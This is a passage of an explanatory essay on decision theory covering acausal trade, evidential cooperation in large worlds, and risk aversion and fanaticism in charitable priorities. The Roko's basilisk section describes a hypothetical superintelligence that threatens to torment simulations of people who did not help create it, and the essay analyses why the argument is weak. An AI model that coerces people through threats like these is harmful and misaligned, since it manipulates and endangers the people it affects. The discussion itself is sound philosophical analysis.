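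Schwarz also denies that the rarity of conflicts matters much in judging the theories themselves, because a clearly bad recommendation in an invented case would still count against a theory. Rarity matters more in judging practical conclusions. If conflicts are rare, most everyday advice will pass the dependence test, as the advice to study for an exam or carry an umbrella usually does. Arguments that rely on correlated decisions still need the test, because conflicts are most likely there. In the voting example, it would not be enough for Bermúdez to show that a well-informed voter learns little from her own choice. With 5 million like-minded people, EDT and CDT agree only if her vote changes her credence that each of the others will vote by less than about 0.02 percentage points.

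## Acausal trade and cooperation across a large universe

Some writers argue that we should cooperate with civilisations so distant that no signal will ever pass between us, and that we can expect them to cooperate with us. More depends on the decision theory here than in any earlier case. Someone who rejects EDT may still have reasons to vote, because a single vote might decide an election, but on CDT nothing we do can bring us a benefit from these civilisations. The argument for cooperating is easiest to follow in a game that people can play by post.

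### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter set out the reasoning in 1983 and called it superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a simplified version of a game that Hofstadter ran with friends and colleagues. Twenty players receive the same letter and reply with C or D, without consulting one another. Replying C adds $2 to every other player's winnings, and replying D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about her own money and learns from the letter that the organiser picked people who think alike about such puzzles.

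Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D, so CDT recommends D. But if everyone sends D, each player gets $5, and if everyone sends C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. EDT recommends C if sending it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, or about 13 percentage points in the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates. EDT can therefore recommend cooperation even when the players are much less alike than the identical programs discussed earlier.

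Hofstadter relied on shared rationality more than on similarity. If the letter has one rational answer, rational players will all find it, just as they would in long division. "Schoolchildren do not choose what 507 divided by 13 is," he wrote; "they figure it out." A causalist can agree that rational players will all give the same answer and still insist that the answer is D. Hofstadter's argument also requires the claim that a player should look for the answer that works best when everyone gives it, and the two sides disagree about that claim.

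The rule that works best for everyone can differ from ordinary cooperation. In another of Hofstadter's games, which LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes, 20 players can each ask for a billion dollars, and a player gets it only if nobody else asks. If all of them ask, or none does, they get nothing, so the best shared rule is to ask with a probability of 1 in 20. This gives a 38% chance that exactly one player asks, and each player's expected winnings are about $19 million.

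A player called Dennis might hope to do better in the first game with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Oesterheld points out that the other players don't share his interest in exempting Dennis. If they reasoned the same way, each would exempt themselves instead, and everyone would defect.

Information about the other players can also destroy cooperation. Suppose a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells you, before you post your card, that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. You now learn almost nothing more about them from your own choice, so EDT recommends D, as CDT does. If every player hears a forecast like this, nearly all of them defect, and the forecasts come true. UDT recommends C whatever the postal worker says, because it judges policies from the point before anyone has heard from him, and ignoring him is the better policy from there.

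People on Earth usually have information about how others will act, such as polls before an election. Oesterheld therefore thinks superrationality matters little in dealings between them. We have no comparable information about civilisations beyond our reach, so our own decisions could be stronger evidence about theirs.

### Trading by prediction

Superrational players cooperate because they are alike, but acausal trade can also take place between very different agents, provided each can predict the other. In LessWrong's example, one agent can use only time to get what it wants and another can use only space. If the first agent is somewhere with plenty of space and little time, it can use the space on the second agent's behalf. It does so because it expects the second agent to return the favour in the opposite situation, but only if the first is an agent that would help too.

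According to LessWrong, neither agent can do better by backing out at the last moment, because a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and never cooperated. Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same problem with his driver, and causalists give the same reply in both cases.

Trade of this kind requires each participant to work out that the other probably exists, what it wants and how it will decide, and to be able to do something the other values. Humans can't predict alien civilisations in such detail, so the argument that applies most directly to us uses correlated decisions instead.

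### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld proposed this idea as multiverse-wide superrationality, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can gain 1 unit of value by reducing it further, or use the same resources to provide 100 units to distant agents who care about art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but could relieve a great deal of suffering there with few resources. If the two reason alike, the first person's choice to help is evidence that the second will help too, and if both help, each does better by her own standards.

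The argument needs five premises:

1. The universe contains a very large number of agents whom we can't affect. Space may be infinite, for example, or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be true.
2. Some of these agents make decisions that correlate with ours, and their values differ from ours.
3. The correlation gives us a reason to cooperate.
4. We know enough about what these agents value, including whether they care about what happens in our part of the universe.
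5. We can do something that serves those values at an acceptable cost to our own.

Physicists and biologists can supply evidence about the first, fourth and fifth premises whichever decision theory is right. The theories differ over the second and third.

| | CDT | EDT | Logical theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to link the decisions (premise 2) | Can accept that they correlate | My act is evidence about theirs | Their decisions depend on the same procedure as mine |
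| Whether the link is a reason to cooperate (premise 3) | No | Yes | Yes |

The entry for CDT needs some qualification. Wolfgang Spohn's version recommends both one-boxing and superrational cooperation. The standard version can recommend committing in advance to cooperate, as it can recommend committing to one-box in Newcomb's problem. It does so, for instance, if someone is about to be copied and will then play Hofstadter's game against the copies. But distant civilisations aren't copies of our future selves, so committing now has no effect on them. Oesterheld thinks a weaker form of the argument holds under CDT if the many-worlds interpretation is true.

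The logical theories' support for the conclusion is also less secure than it appears in the table, because no one has solved the problem of logical counterfactuals for agents who reason only somewhat alike. Some people would accept the conclusion without being confident of either theory, because they think the stakes if EDT is correct are large enough to outweigh a low credence in it. This argument is called the Evidentialist's Wager.

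Oesterheld doesn't assume that anyone closely resembles us. Even if 99.99% of agents made decisions unrelated to ours, a billion others might remain. If our cooperating made each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we could expect 10 million more cooperators. He also considers whether some agents might do the opposite of what we do. This can only be so common, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. In a large group, the average correlation between two members can be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

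### Treutlein's bargaining model

Even agents who are sure that they should cooperate have to decide what cooperating consists of. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three people who can send each other cake but can't talk:

| | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | One of each | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 | Three vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| Player 3 | One strawberry | 1 | 1 |

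If the three players keep the cakes they have, the cakes are worth 3, 3 and 1 to them, respectively. If player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 one strawberry, and player 3 two vanilla, the values would rise to 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also make everyone better off. When player 1 sends a strawberry cake, it isn't clear which act by player 2 would count as doing the same thing.

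Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that they must do so to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That leaves open which weights to use. Treutlein objects to putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up, because this can leave some participants worse off than if they had never cooperated. He suggests treating the choice of weights as a bargaining problem, although nobody actually bargains.

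In his model, each player lives in a separate universe and belongs to a type, which consists of her values and the options open to her. She doesn't know the other players' types, but her own type gives her evidence about them. Treutlein assumes that what happens in each universe adds to her utility separately. If there are enough universes, what she does in her own is a negligible part of the total, and what matters is how players of each type behave. A compromise then benefits her type if

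the chance that another player is of a different type × what such players do for her values

is greater than

the chance that another player is of her own type × what such players give up.

Treutlein favours using the Nash bargaining solution to pick a compromise. It maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. It follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents who can't communicate might all choose it.

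He then examines how the gains depend on players' beliefs, using two types who can each spend resources on either type's values, with diminishing returns. Suppose the returns are proportional to the square root of spending, and let q be each player's credence that any other player is of the other type. If everyone spends a share x of her resources on the other type, the value a player expects from each other universe is (1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x, compared with 1 − q if nobody compromises. Choosing the best x gives these results:

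| Credence that another player is of the other type (q) | Share spent on the other type | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When q is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", following Stuart Armstrong. A player who thinks potential partners are rare expects less from them, and they do less for her because they think her type is rare too. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly.

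Treutlein's model also shows how cooperation depends on decision theory. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution in game theory, each player does what is best while treating the others' acts as fixed. In this model, that means everyone pursues only her own values. Treutlein therefore uses Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given what her act indicates about the others. He proves that every outcome that is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore consistent with evidential reasoning. But many mutually incompatible compromises are also consistent with it, so the proof doesn't determine which beliefs a player ought to have about the others.

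Treutlein leaves other problems open. A subgroup can sometimes do better by abandoning the general compromise for one of its own, and then everyone also has to work out which group to join. When two agents cooperate, they can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. It is also unclear what "no agreement" means for agents who will never meet.

### Whether we correlate with people who disagree with us

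An evidentialist can accept all of this and still doubt that ECL should affect what anyone does. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents plausibly correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, my cooperation is mostly evidence that people who already want what I want will give some of it up. DiGiovanni thinks this probably applies to advanced superintelligences as well as to humans and early AI systems.

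Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers someone who can spend money either on simulations of herself, which hardly anyone else values, or on something that everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. If she chooses the shared good, that is evidence that all the agents who correlate with her will choose it too, and she values what each of them produces. If she chooses the simulations, she benefits only from the agents who would also simulate her. The advantage of the shared good is therefore the number of correlated agents who value it divided by the number who share her private aims, with each agent weighted by the strength of the correlation.

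Suppose that for every agent who shares her private aims, there are 1,000 who share only the common one:

| How much more strongly she correlates with agents who share her private aims | Advantage of the shared good |
|---|---|
| No more strongly | 1,001 times |
| 100 times | 11 times |
| 10,000 times | 1.1 times |

If she values a dollar's worth of simulations 500 times as much as a dollar's worth of the shared good, cooperation is worthwhile in the top row but not in the other two. A larger universe wouldn't change this, because it would contain more agents of both sorts in the same proportion. Oesterheld's 10 million extra cooperators therefore don't by themselves show that cooperation is worthwhile. We also need to know how many agents with our own values would give something up.

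The calculation changes for someone whose private aims concern only her own consumption. Nobody elsewhere shares those aims, so even a weak correlation with a great many agents could make the shared good the better choice for her, provided she cares a little about what happens in places she can never visit.

Oesterheld anticipated a similar objection, that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves, and replied that agents with all kinds of values could follow EDT. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (written in 2023 and posted in 2025), Jim Buhler answers that sharing a decision theory isn't enough. Two agents must also have seen similar evidence and process it in similar ways. Even one person might reach different conclusions from the same argument depending on her mood or on who presented it. Buhler compares correlated decisions to similarities between animals,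 which more often come from common ancestry than from separate evolution.

This makes it plausible that an agent who shares my values and history correlates with me more strongly than a random alien does. But if such aliens vastly outnumber the agents like me, they could still matter more in total. Nobody has a good estimate of the correlations or the numbers, and Forethought reports that the essay's authors disagree about how closely values and decision procedures correlate. DiGiovanni's objection therefore means that we can't assume the gains are large, though it doesn't show that they are small.

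### Whether it should change anyone's priorities

Buhler accepts that people should in theory take part in ECL, but he denies that it gives them a reason to change which causes they work on, because they can't tell what the relevant agents value or in what proportions. Someone who guesses is more likely to sacrifice her own aims for nothing than to gain from trade. He recommends acting as if ECL made no difference until someone can make better guesses. He notes that his views have changed since he wrote the post, and that he thinks DiGiovanni's version of the case is better.

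Oesterheld agrees that we know too little about distant values to say what ECL implies about issues such as drug laws or the death penalty. He thinks biological and cultural evolution give us weak evidence about those values, and he recommends acts that would suit many of them. These include promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our better-informed descendants practise superrational cooperation. Many people already favour the first three for other reasons, so that advice is fairly robust but depends little on ECL.

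Some possible implications are more distinctive. Treutlein gives the example of people who campaign to spread their moral views. If their campaigning is evidence that people with opposing views are campaigning elsewhere, the efforts may cancel out. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists other possible consequences that its author considers plausibly important.

A few people already act on ideas like these. In Manifund's *Acausal safety*, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen ask for money to study how AI systems reason about decision theory and to make them less likely to favour CDT without good reason. They argue that handling acausal interactions well could multiply the value humanity creates. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund them, described the work as "sign uncertain", meaning that even successful research might do more harm than good. Part of the case for the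 project does not depend on acausal trade, because AI systems that reason badly about decisions could also fail to cooperate with agents they can affect.

### The exchange between Davidson and Dai

Tom Davidson argued in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (first half of 2026) that anyone interested in acausal trade would want to simulate a world like ours, because our civilisation may soon be able to make binding commitments about its whole future. A simulation of the present would show who is likely to hold power afterwards, what they value and whether they would trade. Even someone who simulated us for entertainment could sell this information to traders.

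Wei Dai objected that we can't be very sure acausal trade happens. We have no formal decision theory we can be confident in, or even one without clearly serious flaws, so we can't derive acausal trade as the solution to a decision problem. Even if trade is possible, whoever simulates us might follow a theory that doesn't recommend it, or we might have nothing they want.

Davidson answered that he wasn't very sure either, but he drew on the earlier comparison with ethics to argue that people can be confident about acausal trade without a complete decision theory. EDT and UDT both seem to support it, and CDT allows a form of it through simulations. Trade could therefore happen even if only some powerful agents accepted one of these theories. Dai replied that people are bad at listing all the plausible solutions to a philosophical question and at finding flaws in ideas they like, and that he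 wouldn't defer much to specialists who had become confident.

Dai and Davidson are partly arguing about different claims. Whether some agents trade depends on which decision theories they accept, and they could accept a false one. Dai's point that we lack a sound theory is therefore a weaker objection to Davidson's prediction than to the claim that we ought to trade. But for the prediction to come true, agents who accept a theory that recommends trade must also be able to find suitable partners. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* notes that choosing policies as UDT recommends makes good use of existing coordination but doesn't create coordination between strangers.

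Davidson's point about CDT is correct, but it concerns a different kind of trade, one that doesn't require correlated decisions. Suppose a civilisation can't tell whether it is the original or a simulation, and thinks that simulators reward generous behaviour. If being generous means giving up 1 unit and the reward is 100 units, CDT recommends generosity when the civilisation is more than 1% confident that it is in such a simulation, because there its generosity would cause the reward. The simulators also need a reason to give the reward. They have one if they suspect that someone is simulating them to see whether they give it. But a causalist who is certain that she isn't in a simulation has no reason, on this argument, to cooperate with anyone beyond her causal reach.

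Dai also suggested that trade might break down because there are too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all. Traders would have to simulate a sample and base their offers on how civilisations behave in general, so each civilisation could enjoy the benefits without contributing. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulated a million others, each would be simulated a million times on average, and traders could reward only those they saw rewarding others. That arrangement could be stable, but so could one in which nobody rewards anyone, and Davidson left open whether civilisations would reach the better one. Forethought argues that ECL removes the temptation to free-ride, since an agent who free-rides should expect others to do the same, but this applies only to agents whose decisions correlate.

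By the credence formula, acausal trade can be fairly likely if several theories support it, even though none of them is established. Dai is right that this doesn't justify being very sure, and Davidson concedes this. Neither offers a way to estimate how common such trade is or what it would require of us.

### Acausal threats

Davidson mentions threats as a possible reason why few civilisations would trade. Agents who can make offers by predicting one another might also be able to make threats the same way. Treutlein shows that a compromise can be worse than a Nash equilibrium if players choose what they would do without an agreement so as to strengthen their bargaining position. Forethought adds that a group which cooperates on shared aims may be easier to threaten, because its members share some dislikes. Forethought doubts that the threatened group would be worse off overall, but thinks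 people who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes could be.

The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who described it in 2010. A future superintelligence wants to have come into existence sooner. It therefore punishes people who knew that it might exist and did nothing to help create it, perhaps by tormenting simulations of them. People who foresee this are supposed to start helping now. The argument needs several premises that ECL does not:

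- Such an AI will exist, and it will be able to harm the person or a simulation whose welfare matters to her.
- The AI will carry out the punishment, although by then it can't change whether anyone helped. On CDT, punishing people at that point would be a waste of resources, so the AI would have to follow a theory that judges whole policies.
- The person can predict the AI well enough for her fear to depend on what it would really do. If she would be just as frightened whether or not it was going to punish anyone, then punishing gains it nothing.
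- She would give in. FDT recommends refusing blackmail when the blackmailer can predict refusal, and an AI that expected her to refuse would have no reason to threaten her.
- No other possible AI would punish her for helping.

The premise about prediction is especially weak, because no human can work out in detail what a superintelligence would decide. The person's own decision theory matters less than one might expect. If she were convinced that the AI would exist and would punish her for not helping, helping could also be rational under CDT, because the punishment would be an effect of her choice.

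## Disputes about risk and very small probabilities

Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that Roko's basilisk is real might still feel she should act on it, because the punishment could be terrible enough to make up for the low probability. Her worry comes from multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, which CDT and EDT both do. The two theories disagree about which probabilities to use, but some philosophers deny that a rational person has to maximise an expectation at all. Causalists and evidentialists can take either side of this second dispute. The answer matters a great deal to donors, because some charities offer a modest benefit that is nearly certain and others a small chance of an enormous one.

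### Expected value, expected utility and risk

Under expected value theory, people should maximise the expected amount of whatever they are pursuing, such as money or lives saved. Under expected utility theory, they should maximise expected utility, and utility can rise more slowly than the amount. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) illustrates the difference with a choice between $49 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss has the higher expected value, at $50. But if a person's utility is the square root of the money she gets, the $49 has a utility of 7 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so under expected utility theory she should take the $49.

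Some cautious choices are harder to explain this way. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At one, she is sure to see 49 new species. At the other, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and will otherwise see none. Each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last, and pleasure is all she cares about. It still seems reasonable for her to choose the 49. Expected utility theory can allow this only if her utilities reflect her attitude to risk as well as how good each outcome is for her.

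The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps these two things apart in her risk-weighted expected utility theory, published in 2013. For a gamble with two outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r represents the person's attitude to risk, and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of something better counts as only 25%, so Sheila's gamble scores 25 and she should choose the 49.

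Now suppose you can either save 100 lives for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 20,000, and you value every life equally.

- Expected value: 100 for the certain option, and 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 for the gamble
- Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p²: 100 for the certain option, and 0.0001 × 20,000 = 2 for the gamble

A milder risk function, r(p) = p^1.1, gives the gamble a score of about 126, so it is still the better choice. It stops being the better choice when the exponent passes about 1.15. Buchak's theory permits many risk functions, so two people with the same credences and values can rationally choose differently.

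Defenders of expected value often appeal to the long run. If 1,000 people each took this gamble independently, they would have only about a 3% chance of saving fewer lives in total than if they had all chosen the certain option. Bradley Monton answers that a person lives only once and makes too few choices for luck to even out. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks this answer works better for choices about one's own life than for moral ones, because many people's separate decisions together determine how well the world goes. But the long-run argument is weaker if the chances are so small that probably nobody will ever win, or if the gambles aren't independent because they all concern the same possible catastrophe.

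### The Allais choices

Buchak's theory can permit the popular choices between Allais's gambles, which expected utility theory rules out. It helps to picture the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble with three outcomes | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
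| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

The popular choices are the certain million and the 10% chance of $5 million. Suppose $1 million has utility 1, $5 million has utility 2, and r(p) = p². With three outcomes, the formula multiplies each increase in utility by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901, slightly less than the certain million, which scores 1. The 11% chance scores 0.0121 and the 10% chance scores 0.02, so the theory recommends both popular choices.

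These choices violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. In each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same on both options, and without them the two pairs are identical. Critics of Buchak's theory ask why those tickets should matter. Defenders reply that the tickets determine whether $1 million is guaranteed, and that a person may reasonably care about a guarantee, which is a feature of the whole gamble.

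Violating the axiom also causes trouble in a sequence of choices. Suppose a woman with this risk function can choose between the certain million and the three-outcome gamble either now or after hearing whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If she hears that it is, the gamble gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million. She would then take the gamble, although she now prefers the certain million. So she would pay a small fee to choose before hearing anything, and so avoid free information. A defender can reply, as causalists do about the man who buys boxes, that it may be sensible to pay to limit choices one can't otherwise control. But someone who maximises expected utility, and whose tastes don't change, never needs to pay such a fee.

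Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, raise a problem for policies that follow other people's attitudes to risk. Ann and Bob both have preferences like those in Allais's case. One policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. The other gives Ann a 98% chance of the small benefit and a 1% chance of the large one, and gives Bob a 2% chance of the small one. Each prefers their own chances under the first policy. Yet Kowalczyk and Venkatesh arrange the chances so that, under both policies, there is a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. The policies differ only in who gets what, so an impartial policymaker should apparently be indifferent between them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that a preference about risk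 can be rational without showing what is in a person's interest.

### Fanaticism

Buchak's kind of risk aversion makes long shots less attractive, but a large enough prize can still make up for any probability, however low. With r(p) = p², a 1% chance of saving more than a million lives is better than saving 100 for certain. At odds of one in a billion, the gamble would have to save more than 10²⁰ lives. Philosophers call this feature fanaticism: for any certain good, however large, and any probability, however small, there is some greater good such that having that chance of it is better.

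In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's intuition is against this, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

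*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

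Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive options:

- **Recklessness:** accept the final ticket in place of the certain year. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** refuse some exchange along the way, even though it barely lowers the probability and no increase in the prize would change the answer.
- **Non-transitivity:** hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

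Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside. The best-known problem with non-transitive preferences is that a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may pay for a series of exchanges that leaves her with the option she started with.

### The costs of timidity

Timid theories usually give utility an upper limit, so that near the limit even a vast increase in the prize adds almost nothing. This is compatible with expected utility theory, but it can give nearly the same utility to outcomes that differ greatly in value. Baker considers a utility function that approaches 100 as value increases and gives both 10,000 and 100,000 units of value a utility of almost exactly 100. A 51% chance of 10,000 units then ranks above a 49% chance of 100,000. A higher limit would reverse that ranking, but the same problem would arise at higher stakes.

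An upper limit on utility also makes decisions depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose the utility of a world with x good lives is x / (x + 1,000), which is always below 1. You can add 100 good lives for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 5,000. If there have been no other good lives, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.091 and the gamble 0.083. If there have already been a million good lives, the gamble adds about five times as much expected utility as the certain option. So you might have to find out how many people flourished in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. Wilkinson finds this absurd, as do Beckstead and Thomas, and all three argue that other ways of avoiding fanaticism lead to similar problems.

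Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism face a dilemma. Suppose they hold that no prize, however large, makes a one-in-a-billion chance of winning it better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. They must then say whether some prize would make that chance better than saving one life for certain. If so, multiplying both sides of that choice by 1,000 changes the verdict, although every life still counts equally. If not, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. A person would then need to know the probabilities with unlimited precision before choosing.

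Opponents of fanaticism have some answers. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that the general principles behind two of these arguments, including the one about distant events, are inconsistent with fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without giving up other very plausible principles. But he suggests a middle position, in which people may decline to rank some long shots against guaranteed goods.

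Reckless theories have serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that these theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above any finite good. The theories also conflict with plausible dominance principles. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, although every possible payoff is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore pay a fee to swap whatever she won for a new ticket, even though she knew before playing that she would want to.

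### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and Monton and others have revived the idea. It avoids fanaticism, but the simplest version, which ignores any outcome less likely than some threshold, doesn't work. Ten more years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. If we count these as separate outcomes, we have to ignore them all.

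Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. The repaired version no longer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, but it is still a timid view and has the problems of one. Baker cites an objection from Yoaav Isaacs: if a gamble almost certainly pays a penny but has a tiny chance of bringing doom, a view that ignores tiny probabilities implies that we should take it. Small risks also add up. If a million factories each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, we should expect one death.

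Even a sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities might not change much in practice. According to the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from extortion by anyone who promises them an astronomical reward, but doesn't undermine the case for prioritizing the distant future. The effect of a threshold depends heavily on which probability we compare with it. A 1% risk of human extinction this century is too large to ignore on most proposals, but the difference that one donation makes to that risk may be small enough to ignore.

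### Pettigrew on human extinction

Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve that future. Pettigrew grants, for the sake of argument, that the value of a future is the total happiness in it minus the total suffering, but denies that we must maximise its expected value. He compares doing nothing with donating to a fund that works to prevent extinction in the next century, and with donating to a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. The first donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and the second raises it by the same amount, with the probabilities of all other futures adjusting in proportion.

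The table gives his figures for the case where nobody donates, and the weight each future receives when r(p) = p^1.5. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
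| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 7 million |

The fund has by far the highest expected value, adding about a billion units, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. With the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, so avoiding it matters more than securing the happy one. Pettigrew finds that for any exponent above 1.5, the charity that hastens extinction scores highest and the fund that prevents it scores lowest. An exponent of 1.5 isn't extreme, because Sheila would then value a 50% chance of seeing 100 species about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

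Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to decide instead that something is wrong with the longtermists' account of value, or with judging acts only by their consequences, but he takes no position himself.

His result is sensitive to figures that nobody knows. If the miserable future had a probability of 1 in 10 billion and the other figures stayed nearly the same, the fund would win even with an exponent of 10. The result also requires that preventing extinction makes a miserable future more likely. A fund that made extinction less likely without making a miserable future more likely would only move probability from a worse future to better ones, which is an improvement under every rule here.

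Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use this point against him. They suggest that a risk-averse person should work directly on whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace some chance of a miserable future with an equal chance of a good one than with an equal chance of extinction. They add that attempts to cause extinction would probably not be peaceful and could make a miserable future more likely. These are strong objections to hastening extinction, but they don't restore the original case for preventing it. A risk-averse person would still have to reconsider that case if survival brought a greater chance of misery.

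Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously here, because their choice affects others who do. He imagines a leader who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch with eight roped hikers, without consulting them. Five would go on and three would turn back, and he thinks she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain this by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent, an explanation that doesn't require giving extra weight to cautious attitudes.

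They also doubt that his proposal works for people who don't yet exist, because our choices can affect which attitudes those people have. Suppose parents can have a child now, who would face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up loving risk. If they have the first child, her caution favours having waited, but if they wait, the second child's love of risk favours not having waited. His proposal therefore implies that whatever the parents do, they should have done the opposite.

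### How charitable priorities change with attitudes to risk

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has calculated how several rules for handling risk would rank real and hypothetical charitable projects. The table gives some results from its 2023 report by Laura Duffy, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* A score of 3 means $1,000 produces at least 1,000 units of benefit, a score of 4 means at least 10,000, and so on. The larger negative scores mean a project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so the scores are best compared within a column.

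| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier project against existential catastrophe | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer project against existential catastrophe | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
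| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who is averse to making no difference gives extra weight to the possibility that her own donation achieves nothing or does harm. Even slight aversion of this kind can change the ranking. Suppose she would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain, where someone maximising expected value would accept 1%. She would then reject every project against existential catastrophe that Duffy considered. The figures for these projects assume that their effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

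Duffy models aversion to the worst outcomes as Pettigrew does, by applying Buchak's theory to the state of the whole world. Her results still favour preventing catastrophe under this kind of risk aversion, whereas his do not. The main reason is that the bad possibilities in her model are the loss of humanity's future and the suffering of hens and shrimp, and she leaves a long, miserable human future for later work. So two people can use the same risk-averse theory and reach opposite conclusions about extinction because they disagree about the worst thing that could happen.

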